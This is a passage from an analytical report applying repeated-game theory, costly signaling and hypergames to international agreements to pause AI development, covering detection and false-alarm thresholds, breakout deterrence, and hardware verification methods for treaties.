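In discussing threats of retaliation, we have so far assumed that each country sees at once whether its rival has raced. In practice, governments would depend on inspectors, satellites and spies, and would miss some violations and receive reports of others that never happened. The detection probability, q, is the chance per period that monitoring reports a violation when there is one. The false-alarm rate, f, is the chance that it reports one when there is none.

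The prisoner's dilemma in Gan's model of a verified pause has payoffs T = 3.2, R = 2.5, P = 1.0 and S = 0.6.

### How much detection deters cheating

Suppose both countries restrain until monitoring reports a violation, after which both race forever. A country that races for one period gains T − R = 0.7. With probability q, monitoring reports it, and the country then gets P instead of R in every later period. That loss of 1.5 per period is worth 1.5 × δ/(1 − δ) today, or 13.5 at δ = 0.9. Restraint is an equilibrium if the gain is no larger than q times the loss, which means that

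q ≥ (1 − δ)(T − R) / [δ(R − P)].

The required detection probability is about 5 percent per period at δ = 0.9 and 47 percent at δ = 0.5. Below a δ of about 0.32, even certain detection isn't enough. The same condition also rules out a plan to keep racing until caught, because each time a country escapes detection, it faces the same choice at the same odds.

O'Neill (1991), in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, recounts how the US intelligence community graded the verification of arms treaties in 1979. A 90 to 100 percent chance of detecting a violation counted as "high confidence", 10 to 50 percent as "low" and anything under 10 percent as "very low", so a 5 percent chance would have received the lowest grade. At δ = 0.9, such a system could still deter cheating, because the penalty is about 19 times the gain. But this works only if both governments believe that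 one report would end cooperation for good.

### What false alarms add

O'Neill objects to any scale based on detection alone, because an agency could score 100 percent by announcing a violation every period, whatever the evidence. It would also accuse every innocent country, and the treaty would collapse.

False alarms make the agreement less valuable, since a country that complies can still lose it. Without them, the agreement is worth (R − P)/(1 − δ) more than permanent racing. With them, it is worth only (R − P)/(1 − δ + δf) more. At δ = 0.9 and f = 5 percent, that advantage falls from 15 to about 10.3. Cheating also makes less difference, because it raises the chance of losing the agreement from f to q instead of from zero to q. Restraint is now an equilibrium if

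q ≥ f + (T − R)(1 − δ + δf) / [δ(R − P)].

| Discount factor | No false alarms | 5% false alarms | 10% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| δ = 0.9 | 5% | 12.5% | 20% |
| δ = 0.7 | 20% | 27% | 35% |
| δ = 0.5 | 47% | 54% | 61% |

Both formulas are textbook-style derivations, not results from a paper on AI. With payoffs of T = 3, R = 2 and P = 0, the second is equivalent to a condition that Wolitzky (2024) derives for MIT students in *Lectures 5–6*.

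With Gan's payoffs, each percentage point added to the false-alarm probability f raises the required detection probability q by (T − P)/(R − P), or about 1.47 points, however patient the governments are. Even as δ approaches 1, q must be at least about 1.47 times f, so patience can't make up for a test that barely distinguishes cheating from compliance.

Governments partly choose q and f by deciding how much evidence they need before accusing anyone. A lower standard of proof raises both. Suppose a strict standard gives q = 30 percent and f = 1 percent, while a loose one gives q = 65 percent and f = 10 percent. At δ = 0.9 both standards deter cheating, but each country's average payoff is about 2.38 under the strict standard and only 1.79 under the loose one, because false alarms end the agreement sooner. At δ = 0.5 only the loose standard deters cheating. When one official wants to act on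 weak evidence and another wants proof, their underlying disagreement may therefore be about how much the future counts.

### Responding to an alarm that is probably false

In equilibrium, neither government cheats under the trigger agreement, so every alarm is false and both governments know it. They must respond anyway, because otherwise a government would gain by cheating.

O'Neill found a related puzzle in a model where one side may cheat and the inspecting side must decide whether to accuse it. Better monitoring can make an alarm less convincing, because a rival that knows about the improvement is less likely to cheat. Suppose q is 50 percent, f is 5 percent and the inspecting side thinks there is a 10 percent chance of cheating. After an alarm, it should raise that estimate to about 53 percent. If q improves to 60 percent and f to 4 percent, and the rival now cheats only 2 percent of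 the time, the estimate after an alarm should be only 23 percent. Reagan administration officials had demanded unambiguous evidence of Soviet compliance, but O'Neill argued that more ambiguity can be a sign of a better system. He built the model to clarify such decisions, not to "generate numerical predictions". Wittman (1989), in *Arms Control Verification and Other Games Involving Imperfect Detection*, also found several "paradoxes of information" in agreements that no third party enforces.

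When a false alarm triggers permanent retaliation, both countries lose much of the benefit of restraint. If f is 5 percent, an agreement that both sides keep will last an average of about 20 periods before a false alarm ends it. At δ = 0.9, each country's average payoff is 2.03, well below the 2.5 from lasting restraint. At δ = 0.99, it is only 1.25, because a more patient government gives more weight to the years after the collapse.

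Edward Green and Robert Porter studied a milder response in their 1984 model of a cartel. Firms see the market price but not each other's output, so a low price may mean that a rival cheated or that demand was weak. The firms respond to a low price with a temporary price war, then cooperate again. The same approach works here. If q is 50 percent, f is 5 percent and δ is 0.9, two periods of racing after each alarm are enough to deter cheating, but one period is not. Each country's average payoff rises to 2.38.

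In *Toward a Theory of Discounted Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (1990) developed a general method for finding the best response to noisy reports. They look for a "self-generating" set of payoffs, in which players can achieve any payoff through their actions today and a promise, after each possible report, of some payoff from the same set tomorrow. They also found that these promises need to use only the extremes of the set, which is called the "bang-bang" property.

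If both countries always take the same action, the possible outcomes range from permanent racing to the best cooperation they can sustain. They achieve the best outcome by ignoring most alarms and letting a public lottery decide which one ends cooperation for good. In the example, the lottery would end cooperation after about one alarm in eight, for an average payoff of 2.42. Wolitzky shows that no symmetric arrangement can do better, even with more patient players, because the shortfall from full cooperation, f(T − R)/(q − f), doesn't depend on δ. No government would let a lottery end a treaty, but racing for two periods after each alarm gives close to the same result.

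Governments could avoid most of this loss if monitoring identified which country had cheated, because they could make that country pay the other instead of punishing both. In Wolitzky's version, each player pays a fine whenever it is reported for cheating, and refusing to pay ends cooperation. With the numbers above, the fine would be 0.7/0.45, or about 1.56. Innocent countries would sometimes pay it, but on average each would receive as much as it paid, so both would get the full 2.5. This works for any q above f if the governments are patient enough. However, they would need something to pay with, and a country would have to pay even when it felt wrongly accused.

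### Who sees the report, and how soon

All these arrangements assume that both governments see the same report. If each relies on its own intelligence service, restraint can break down even when both services are very accurate. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 8*, explains why with a two-period example. Suppose the services of governments A and B make errors independently, and A expects B to comply. If A's service reports a violation, A concludes that the service has made a mistake and ignores the report. B can work this out, so it has no reason to comply. Theorists have found ways around this problem, but many depend on players choosing at random in carefully balanced ways. A simpler remedy is for the players to share their observations publicly, and a joint inspectorate that reported to both governments could serve the same purpose.

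Faster reporting can make cooperation harder. *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom, 1991) compares three changes that have the same effect when monitoring is perfect: greater patience, shorter periods between decisions, and quicker reporting of accumulated evidence. When monitoring is imperfect, greater patience always helps, but the other two changes reduce the scope for cooperation between players who are already patient.

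Short review periods provide little evidence of whether a country is cheating. Suppose inspectors issue certificates of compliance at irregular times, averaging four a year for a country that complies and one a year for a country that cheats. If governments review the record once a year, they have about a 2 percent chance of finding no certificate for a country that complies and a 37 percent chance for one that cheats. That difference is easily large enough to deter cheating at δ = 0.9. If they review it every day, they will nearly always find no certificate, whether or not anyone has cheated, so they learn almost nothing from a day without one.

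Waiting for more evidence is safe only if a cheater can't do much harm in the meantime. In an ordinary repeated game, cheating brings a limited gain and the game goes on, but a secret AI program might give the cheater an advantage that the other side could never reverse.

### The price of deterring a breakout

A secret advance by one party to an agreement is called a breakout. Gan models the decisions that two governments, a leader and a follower, make at one public review of a pause:

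1. The leader proposes an amount of monitoring, m, and the follower accepts or refuses. If it refuses, both race.
2. If it accepts, each country pays 27m for the monitoring.
3. Each country secretly chooses whether to race or restrain.
4. If only one races, inspectors find out and truthfully tell both sides, at an average rate of m findings per month.
5. A finding is useful only if it comes within the response window, w, which is the time a country has to act before it loses its position. After a timely finding, that country can resume development, which gives each side P, or keep waiting, which gives it S and the cheater T.

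P is greater than S, so the threat to resume is credible.

Gan calculates the payoffs from assumptions about what governments value. Survival is worth 1 and strategic control another 4, which the countries expect to share equally if both pause or both race. The probability of catastrophe is 10 percent if neither races, 20 percent if one does and 40 percent if both do. Racing lowers a country's payoff by 0.8 and pausing lowers it by 0.2. The payoff when both pause, R, is 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5, and the payoff for racing while the other pauses, T, is 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2.

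The chance of a finding within the window is 1 − e^(−mw). A cheater gets P if that happens and T if it doesn't, and compliance has to be worth at least as much as this gamble. This gives the condition for deterrence:

m ≥ ξ/w, where ξ = ln[(T − P)/(R − P)] = ln(2.2/1.5) = 0.383.

If inspectors have 12 months to discover a breakout, restraint holds only if m, the rate at which they discover one, is at least 0.032 per month. At that rate they would take 31 months on average and would have only a 32 percent chance of discovering the breakout in time. That chance is enough to deter cheating because a cheater gains 0.7 if it succeeds and loses 1.5 if it fails. The repeated game at δ = 0.9 requires only a 5 percent chance, because a cheater there risks losing 13.5 for the same gain.

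At this threshold, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. The governments would need six times as much monitoring to reduce that to 10 percent. A negotiator who says inspections would deter a breakout and a general who says they would probably miss one can therefore both be right about the same system.

Neither government will spend more on monitoring than it gains from cooperation, so 27m can't exceed R − P = 1.5, and m can't exceed about 0.056. Even at that level, more than half of breakouts would succeed with a 12-month window. The limits on m imply a critical window of 0.383/0.056, or about 6.9 months. If the countries have less time than that to respond, deterrence requires more monitoring than they will pay for.

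Mutual racing remains an equilibrium no matter how accurate the monitoring is. If A expects B to cheat after signing, A gets about 0.73 on average from restraint and 1.0 from racing, before paying for the monitoring. Accurate monitoring makes restraint possible, but each government still has to expect restraint from the other, as in other repeated games.

### Why time runs out during a pause

In Gan's main example, the follower is six months behind, and 81 percent of its initial progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader. The follower gains less from these ideas as the gap closes, so it would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. If the follower broke out at the start of the pause, the leader would have that long to respond.

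During the pause, neither country's AI becomes more capable, but both countries keep installing chips. Computing power doubles every six months, and research capacity doubles every year. A secret program that starts later in the pause has the same distance to cover but more computing power, so it takes less time to catch up.

| Month of the pause | Months the leader has to respond | Findings per month needed | Payoff from cooperation after monitoring costs |
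|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Mutual racing gives each country a payoff of 1.0, so both would still pay for the monitoring at month 18 but not at month 24. The window reaches its critical length at month 18.9. After that, inspectors could still deter cheating, but both governments would rather race than pay for enough of them.

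A treaty that fixed one standard of detection for the whole pause would therefore become unsafe. Detecting a breakout ten months after it began would be soon enough at the start of the pause, but a follower that broke out at month 12 would have overtaken the leader by the time it was detected. Gan suggests tightening the standard over time or scheduling an earlier restart. The equations also imply that the window would stop shrinking if computing power stopped growing, so limits on new chips could partly replace inspections.

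### Rivals that are nearly equal

The window is shorter when the two countries are more alike. A follower six months behind that has as much computing power as the leader, and gains nothing from the leader's ideas, would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, which is more than the countries would pay for. If monitoring cost half as much, an agreement could at least begin.

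If the two countries are level, whichever one cheats is ahead immediately, so if any lead were decisive, no amount of monitoring could deter cheating. Gan therefore asks how large a lead a cheater would need, measured in months of full-speed progress. If a six-month lead is decisive, the countries can't reach an agreement. If a nine-month lead is needed, cooperation is possible until month 5.7, and if a 12-month lead is needed, until month 12.4.

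This complicates Goldstein and Salib's argument that a close race favors a truce. Two evenly matched countries may both want a truce more than a leader and a laggard would, but they may also find it harder to police.

### Which inputs move the date

| Change to the main example | Last month in which cooperation is possible |
|---|---|
| No change | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never possible |
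| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Resuming development takes two months | 10.9 |
| The leader would get 55 percent of control in a race | 10.8 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Full-speed development takes 36 months, not 18 | 19.1 |

By month 31.8 of a 36-month pause, so little time is left that the leader would restart before a cheater could catch up. The game no longer applies by then, so deterrence doesn't fail at that month with monitoring at half the cost.

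Gan varied five inputs one at a time: the diffusion of ideas, growth in computing power, the cost of monitoring, the discount rate and the length of the takeoff. Growth in computing power and the cost of monitoring moved the date most. That comparison is more useful than any of the dates. People who disagree about whether a long pause could work would learn more by asking how much it costs inspectors to find a secret program and how fast each side's stock of chips will grow than by arguing about how quickly AI would advance at full speed. Doubling the length of the takeoff hardly moves the date.

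The dates still aren't estimates of how long a treaty would last, and small changes in the assumed payoffs can shift them substantially. If an undetected breakout were worth 4.0 instead of 3.2, ξ would rise to 0.69, and the burden of deterrence would be slightly more than the countries would accept, even on the first day.

In Gan's model, inspectors also never report a violation that didn't happen. As an extension that isn't in the paper, suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a false finding makes both countries resume development, whether or not anyone has cheated. The monitoring needed for deterrence doesn't change, because a false finding leaves a cheater and an honest country with the same payoff. But each country's gain from the agreement falls from 1.5 to 1.35, so each is willing to spend less on monitoring. The critical window rises to about 7.7 months, and cooperation becomes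 impossible at around month 16.

Most of the models compared earlier favor restraint as the shared danger of a race grows, but in this one, too much danger can make an agreement impossible to enforce. The AI scenario behind the rest of the model assumes that a race ends in catastrophe 80 percent of the time, a higher risk than in Gan's payoffs. At those odds, a leader that discovered a breakout would rather keep waiting than race, so its threat to resume wouldn't be credible and monitoring couldn't deter anyone. After about six months of safety research, a race would be survivable enough to make the threat credible, and cooperation would be possible from month 6.1 to month 10.4. In a milder version, where a race ends in catastrophe 28 percent of the time, the threat is credible from the first day, but the countries gain so little from a pause that they would find enough monitoring worthwhile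 only until month 0.1.

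## What signals and inspections must show, and what they cost

Accurate inspections can deter cheating, but mutual racing remains an equilibrium, so each government also needs a reason to expect restraint from the other. Wagman (2026) writes in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that restraint makes sense only if each side has "sufficient confidence" that the other is also constrained. One can use a stylized game to calculate how much confidence is sufficient.

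### How much evidence a distrustful government needs

In the running example with c = 2, a country should restrain if it is at least 60 percent sure that its rival will. If it is only 40 percent sure, it puts the odds that its rival will restrain at 2 to 3, and it needs them to be at least 3 to 2. By Bayes' rule, new evidence multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio, which is the chance of seeing that evidence from a country that will restrain divided by the chance of seeing it from one that will race. To raise the odds from 2/3 to 3/2, the ratio must be at least 2.25.

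A gesture that 90 percent of restrainers and 40 percent of racers would make is just strong enough. If the rival doesn't make it, trust falls to 10 percent. Two independent pieces of evidence with ratios of 1.5 would also be enough, though two speeches by the same minister are hardly independent. A government that starts at 20 percent trust needs evidence with a ratio of 6. If c is 3, the threshold is only 40 percent, so a government that starts at 40 percent needs no evidence. "They don't trust each other" can therefore hide a disagreement about the rival's record, the value of new evidence or how dangerous a race would be.

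The same arithmetic applies to inspections. A clean report has a likelihood ratio of (1 − f)/(1 − q), where q is the detection probability and f is the false-alarm rate. If f is 5 percent, q must be at least 58 percent for the ratio to reach 2.25. In Gan's main example, which has no false alarms, a 32 percent chance of timely detection is enough to deter a breakout, but a clean report would have a ratio of only about 1.5 and raise trust from 40 to about 49 percent. Inspections could still work if each government believed they deterred the other, but the inspection record wouldn't be enough to convince a skeptic.

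*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes testing a random sample of finished AI chips for tampering. If inspectors test one chip in a thousand, they have a 63 percent chance of picking at least one of 1,000 compromised chips. If the tests always recognize tampering, a clean result is about 2.7 times as likely when no chips are compromised as when 1,000 are. With 100 compromised chips, the chance of picking one is under 10 percent and the ratio falls to about 1.1, so a clean result is much weaker evidence against small-scale cheating than against large-scale cheating.

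### Signals that a racer would not pay for

A gesture is informative only if racers are less willing than restrainers to make it. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two ways for leaders to make their statements costly. They can sink costs by spending on something immediately, such as mobilizing troops, or tie their hands by arranging to suffer later if they break their word, for example because voters would punish them. In the equilibria of Fearon's models, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd 2000) applies costly signals to building trust, and finds that trustworthy players can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of cooperation.

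In the running example, suppose country A is either a restrainer that puts c at 2 or a racer that puts it at 1, and B will restrain only if A's signal convinces it that A is a restrainer. Being believed raises a restrainer's payoff from 5 to 7, so it would give up as much as 2 to send the signal. It raises a racer's payoff from 6 to 7.2, so a racer would give up at most 1.2. A signal that lowers A's payoff by 1.5 therefore separates the two, because only a restrainer would send it.

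This works because the racer differs from the restrainer only in fearing a catastrophe less. If instead both put c at 2, but the racer values first place at 20 rather than 10, being believed is worth 3.2 to the racer, and it would give up more than any restrainer to be believed. Before proposing a gesture that requires a large sacrifice, an analyst should therefore ask whether the feared kind of rival is careless about AI or especially eager to win.

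In a later version of his theory, Kydd has players meet twice, with lower stakes the first time. Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested this version on 321 people, mostly undergraduates, in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*. "Benign" players had the payoffs of a stag hunt and "hostile" players those of a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each player has a one-in-three chance of being benign, and the first round has 60 percent of the second round's stakes. A hostile player who cooperates in the first round gives up 20 cents for a one-in-three chance of gaining 67 cents later. That chance is worth about 22 cents, so the player gains on average by pretending to be benign. If the first round has 80 percent of the second round's stakes, the player gives up about 27 cents, which is more than the chance is worth. If the first stakes are too high, benign players won't risk cooperating either.

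The volunteers' behavior moved in the predicted direction. Benign players sent under 60 percent of the cooperative signals at the lowest stakes and nearly 85 percent at the highest, and benign pairs cooperated most often in the second round after intermediate stakes. But they cooperated much less than the theory predicts. Kydd holds that the right signals can overcome any amount of initial mistrust, yet when initial trust was low, benign pairs failed to cooperate 60 to 80 percent of the time even at intermediate stakes. A perfect reasoner would need a likelihood ratio of 2.25, and real officials may need more.

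Four signals that often appear in proposals for AI agreements do very differently on this test:

- A public pledge costs a racer almost nothing unless someone will punish it for breaking its word, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1.
- Declaring computing power is also cheap for a racer, which can list the chips its rival already knows about and leave out the rest. The declaration becomes informative when others can compare it with sales records or satellite images.
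- Opening data centers to inspectors costs a racer more, because it can no longer race with those chips. How much this hurts depends on how many it has elsewhere.
- Hardware limits that block large training runs cost a racer most and a restrainer least, since the restrainer didn't intend to do the blocked work. They are informative only if the rival can confirm that the limits are real.

### Promising not to exploit a lead

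In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) study a harder promise. Under the restraint they describe, the United States would keep developing powerful AI without having to slow down, but would commit never to use it to threaten another nation's survival. They worry that a rival might otherwise start a preventive war to stop the United States from gaining a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lasting ability to get its way against everyone else. They doubt AI would make such an advantage possible, but a rival might attack out of fear of it.

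In the model, sunk costs can't show that America is peaceful, because an aggressive America would accept any sunk cost that a peaceful one would. Preventing the war spares both the same losses from fighting, and it also gives the aggressive one a chance to dominate.

Tying hands can work even without revealing a government's intentions. If the penalty for breaking a promise outweighs the value of dominance, even an aggressive government will make the promise and keep it. However, a penalty that looks enormous today might seem trivial to a country that had become much richer and stronger. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. They also describe a type shift problem, in which a new president, or the same one with more power, wants different things.

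Patell and Guest's model implies that a rival will hold off if the probability of being subjugated, multiplied by the harm that would do, is less than the harm from a preventive war. Suppose subjugation would be ten times as bad as the war, so the rival tolerates a 10 percent risk. In the hard setting, the rival is certain that America will gain the advantage. If it also sees a 40 percent chance that America would use it, reassurance requires evidence with a likelihood ratio of 6. In the more feasible setting, which Patell and Guest consider more realistic, the rival is also unsure whether America will gain the advantage. If it sees a 30 percent chance that such an advantage is possible, a 50 percent chance that America would get it first, and the same 40 percent chance that America would use it, the overall risk is 6 percent and the rival needs no further evidence.

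For the near term, they suggest writing respect for sovereignty into the documents that define how AI models should behave, and giving Congress more control over first strikes. They expect no single measure to be enough, though several together might be. Some could backfire. For example, new rules for secret AI weapons programs might lead observers to think that such weapons were coming.

A more speculative option is escrow, in which America would keep many of its AI chips in a country that could seize or destroy them if America broke its promise. This is a reducible cost, which the sender bears up front but can recover. In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek found in experiments that reducible costs can add credibility even when they are low, while the three other kinds he tested helped when they were high. But an aggressive America might take its chips back by force, and Patell and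 Guest say such ideas are far outside current policy.

### Which agreement gives a cheater the smallest head start

Hardware can support two kinds of agreement. In a verification-based agreement, chips report what they are doing, but each country can still physically break the rules. In a ruleset-based agreement, the chips block forbidden work. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* examines which kind would give less of an advantage to the first country that cheats.

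In the paper's model, continued cooperation is worth 1 to each country, winning a race is worth 1.5, and losing or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. If a race has a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, a country gains by cheating only if its chance of winning afterward is more than 1/(1.5 × 0.9), or about 74 percent. The paper acknowledges that a government would probably prefer defeat to extinction. If defeat were worth 0.3, the threshold would fall to about 68 percent.

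The paper gives the wrong formula for the probability of catastrophe above which the agreement is stable however large the head start. When winning is worth U, the paper puts this threshold at 1/U, but its own inequality gives 1 − 1/U. For U = 1.5, the correct threshold is 33 percent, not 67, so the agreement is more stable than the formula suggests. For any U above 2, the paper's threshold is too low, which makes the agreement look more stable than it is.

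The paper tentatively favors verification over chips that block forbidden work. If one country breaks a verification-based agreement and the other notices, the other can start racing at once with its own unrestricted chips. But if a country secretly gets around the restrictions built into chips, it can build a lead while its rival's chips stay locked. This preference would change if a violation lasting only hours could bring decisive power, since nobody could respond in time, but the paper considers that implausible at present. A verification-based agreement could still collapse into an especially dangerous race, because both countries would have large stocks of chips ready for the work they had given up.

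### Inspections that reveal too much

In Gan's model, an agreement fails when the necessary monitoring costs more than the countries gain from cooperating. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the main obstacle is how much monitoring reveals. They treat the budget for inspections as negligible next to the costs of arming and war. In their model, monitoring must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting country would rather attack or build up its own arms than keep the deal. If deterring cheating takes more transparency than is safe, no agreement is possible even if inspections are free.

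Without this trade-off, a deal is always possible in their model, however tempting it is to cheat, and monitoring never has to be perfect. But the model assumes that monitoring never produces false alarms.

Coe and Vaynman support their argument with three historical periods. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections even though it had suspended its weapons programs by 1996, because it believed the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses, and the most successful agreement covered large warships, which spies could count without permission. During the Cold War, most superpower agreements limited weapons that each side could monitor on its own. Because these cases include both agreements and failures, they test the theory better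 than cases chosen for a single outcome would.

According to Coe and Vaynman, the trade-off is worse when military equipment resembles civilian equipment or when other secrets are kept in the same place. Advanced AI would probably have both problems. The same chips can train a forbidden model or run a permitted one, and a data center may hold valuable model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), unpublished research methods and military work. Its layout would also help a rival plan sabotage.

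Gan's model could include a limit on how much monitoring governments would accept for security reasons. In the model, the monitoring needed for deterrence rises above 0.04 findings per month between months 6 and 12 of the pause. If governments thought that anything above that rate would expose too much, the agreement would fail then instead of at month 18.9. Inspection methods that reveal less would help, but cheaper inspections wouldn't.

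### Which methods are ready

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 hardware mechanisms and finds that those most needed for treaties are the least mature. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) is more optimistic about declared sites, partly because inspectors could fall back on cutting the power. The two assessments are compatible, because it is easier to confirm that a data center is off than that it is doing only permitted work. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests using export checks to test methods for later agreements. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers rules on research itself.

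| Method | Readiness | Main weakness | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' usage and billing records | Usable now | Omit chips that a developer owns and runs itself | Ansari |
| Power monitoring | Usable now for rough detection | Can't tell AI training from other heavy computing | Ansari |
| Remote video inspection | Relatively established | Relatively invasive | *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* |
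| Satellite detection | Reliable above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 high-end chips | May miss smaller sites | Koopmanschap and Barten |
| Software that recognizes AI training | 95 percent accurate with cooperative operators | No systematic tests against deliberate disguise | Ansari |
| Checking what data trained a model | Needs more research | Methods not ready to use | *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* |
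| Meters built into chips | Needs research and development | No working prototypes | Ansari |

Ansari cites an estimate that built-in meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely, so a three-year pause that began now would end before they were common. Other researchers are working on methods that need less access to the chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the connection between a data center's computing clusters and the outside world. This might ease the security problem if it works against a determined cheater.

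Finding hidden chips is the weakest part of verification. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners, but located the buildings for only 15 percent of the total. Epoch looked only for large sites and used public sources, so intelligence agencies could do better. Koopmanschap and Barten still expect detection to fail before any other part of an agreement, as developers learn to train dangerous models with fewer chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) includes whistleblower programs among its layers of verification, and an insider might reveal a site that satellites miss.

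Hidden sites limit what even perfect inspections of declared ones can show. Suppose a racer would cheat at a hidden site 80 percent of the time. Inspectors who never missed a violation at a declared site would still report nothing wrong in 80 percent of cheating cases, so the likelihood ratio of a clean report is 1.25, and trust rises from 40 to only about 45 percent. To raise it to 60 percent, inspectors would have to cover the sites where at least 56 percent of cheating would occur.

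## Mapping conflicts in which the sides see different games

Signals and inspections help a government find out which kind of rival it faces, provided it has considered that kind. In the signaling examples, country B knew that A was either a restrainer or a racer and only had to work out which. A real government may be sure of something false, or may never have considered what turns out to be true.

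### A separate game for each player

In 1977, the British researcher Peter Bennett introduced the hypergame, a model in which each player may see a different game. *HYPANT* (Brumley, 2003), a thesis about a computer program for analyzing hypergames, lists the mistakes players can make. They may misjudge the other side's preferences or options, fail to notice that someone else is involved, or make several of these mistakes at once.

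Harsanyi had already developed a way for game theorists to handle missing information in the late 1960s. A player assigns a probability to each set of preferences its rival might have, as in the earlier example of two governments that each put c at either 1 or 4. Bennett objected that people in real conflicts don't reason with such probabilities. An equally good reason for using hypergames is that nobody can assign a probability to something they haven't thought of. Harsanyi's kind of model can imitate a hypergame if players can be certain of different things, but then every probability is zero or one and adds nothing.

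A hypergame's level depends on how much the players know about the differences between their games. At the first level, each player has its own game and assumes that everyone shares it. At the second level, at least one player knows that the games differ, so the analyst also needs each player's picture of the other's game. At the third level, each player also has a view of how the other side pictures both games. With two players, the model contains two games at the first level, four at the second and eight at the third. Niall Fraser and Keith Hipel, who developed a widely used method for solving hypergames, thought analysts never needed to go higher. *Hypergame Rationalisability* (2025) uses logic programs to work through such chains of beliefs about beliefs.

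An analyst finds the outcome by working out what each player would do in the game it perceives and then combining those choices. The combination may not be an equilibrium of any player's game, so every player can reason correctly and still be surprised by the result.

### The fall of France

In a 1979 study, Bennett and Malcolm Dando applied the idea to the German invasion of France in 1940. French commanders thought Germany could either come through Belgium to the north or attack the Maginot Line, the fortifications on France's eastern border. They planned to send their mobile troops north if the Germans came through Belgium, and down to the Maginot Line if the Germans attacked there. They dismissed a major attack through the Ardennes, the hilly, wooded region between the two, as infeasible. Bennett and Dando concluded that the French plan had no fault in game-theoretic terms, because it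 covered every attack in the game that France perceived.

Fraser and Hipel later analyzed the same case as a second-level hypergame. Brumley gives the stable outcomes they found in its four games:

| Game | Stable outcome |
|---|---|
| France's game | France moves north and Germany attacks in the north |
| Germany's game, as France imagined it | The same |
| France's game, as Germany imagined it | The same |
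| Germany's game | Germany attacks through the Ardennes, whether France moves north or defends the Maginot Line |

Only Germany knew that the two sides were playing different games. The Allies did move into Belgium, while the main German force came through the Ardennes and reached the Channel ten days after the offensive began.

Better estimates of the payoffs in France's game wouldn't have helped, because the option that mattered wasn't in it. The study therefore suggests that planners would benefit from asking what they have ruled out that the other side might do. But Bennett and Dando knew from hindsight which option to add. A French officer using their method in 1939 would already have had to suspect an attack through the Ardennes, and to pick that route out from all the other unlikely ones.

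Players can also know every option and still misread each other's intentions. Before D-Day in 1944, both sides knew that the Allies could land at Normandy or Calais. The Allies planted false clues, such as letting the Germans learn that the Allies were buying maps of the Calais area. In Fraser and Hipel's third-level model, Germany believed that the Allies would land at Calais and that it had tricked them into expecting the defenders at Normandy. The stable outcome of the hypergame was a landing at Normandy and a defense at Calais, which is what happened, though Germany's own analysis pointed to a landing at Calais. *Nationalization of the Suez Canal* (Shupe, Wright and colleagues, 1980) similarly models Egypt's use of surprise in the 1956 crisis. All these analysts already knew the outcomes, so reproducing them is weak evidence that they could have predicted them.

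### Two views of one AI race

Suppose that in the running example Country 1 believes c, the shared harm from racing, is 1, which would make the game a prisoner's dilemma. Country 2 believes c is 2, which would make it a stag hunt. Each assumes the other shares its belief.

| | T | R | P | S | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country 1's game (c = 1) | 7.2 | 7 | 6 | 4.8 | Both race |
| Country 2's game (c = 2) | 6.2 | 7 | 5 | 3.8 | Both race, or both restrain |

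Country 1 races because racing is dominant in its game. It expects Country 2 to race too and expects a payoff of 6. Country 2 has had friendly talks with Country 1 and is 90 percent sure that Country 1 will hold back. That is well above the 60 percent needed, so Country 2 holds back. One country races while the other holds back, which isn't an equilibrium of either game.

Country 1 now gets 7.2, more than it expected, and can explain Country 2's restraint only as a blunder or as cover for a secret program. Country 2 gets 3.8 instead of 7. In the game Country 2 sees, a country that expects the other to hold back loses 0.8 by racing, so Country 2 concludes that Country 1 either didn't trust it or wants something the payoffs leave out, such as dominance. If Country 2 had promised restraint clearly and in public, it will probably suspect dominance and see the racing as hostile. It doesn't consider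 the true explanation, that Country 1 thinks racing is less dangerous than Country 2 does.

If the two countries play again, Country 2 will race too, since racing gives it a payoff of 5 instead of 3.8. Country 1 then sees the behavior it expected, so neither country learns that it was wrong about the other.

The explanations call for different policies. Deterrence might work against a hostile rival, and inspections might reassure a distrustful one. Reassurance would not change Country 1's choice here, because it would race even if it were certain that Country 2 was holding back. Country 1 would need evidence that racing adds more danger than it thinks, enough to put c above 1.2.

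Better mutual understanding doesn't always make restraint more likely. Simply correcting Country 2's mistake would bring the race forward, because Country 2 would race at once if it learned what Country 1 believed. Country 1's payoff would then fall from 7.2 to 6, so Country 1 has a reason to hide how safe it thinks racing is.

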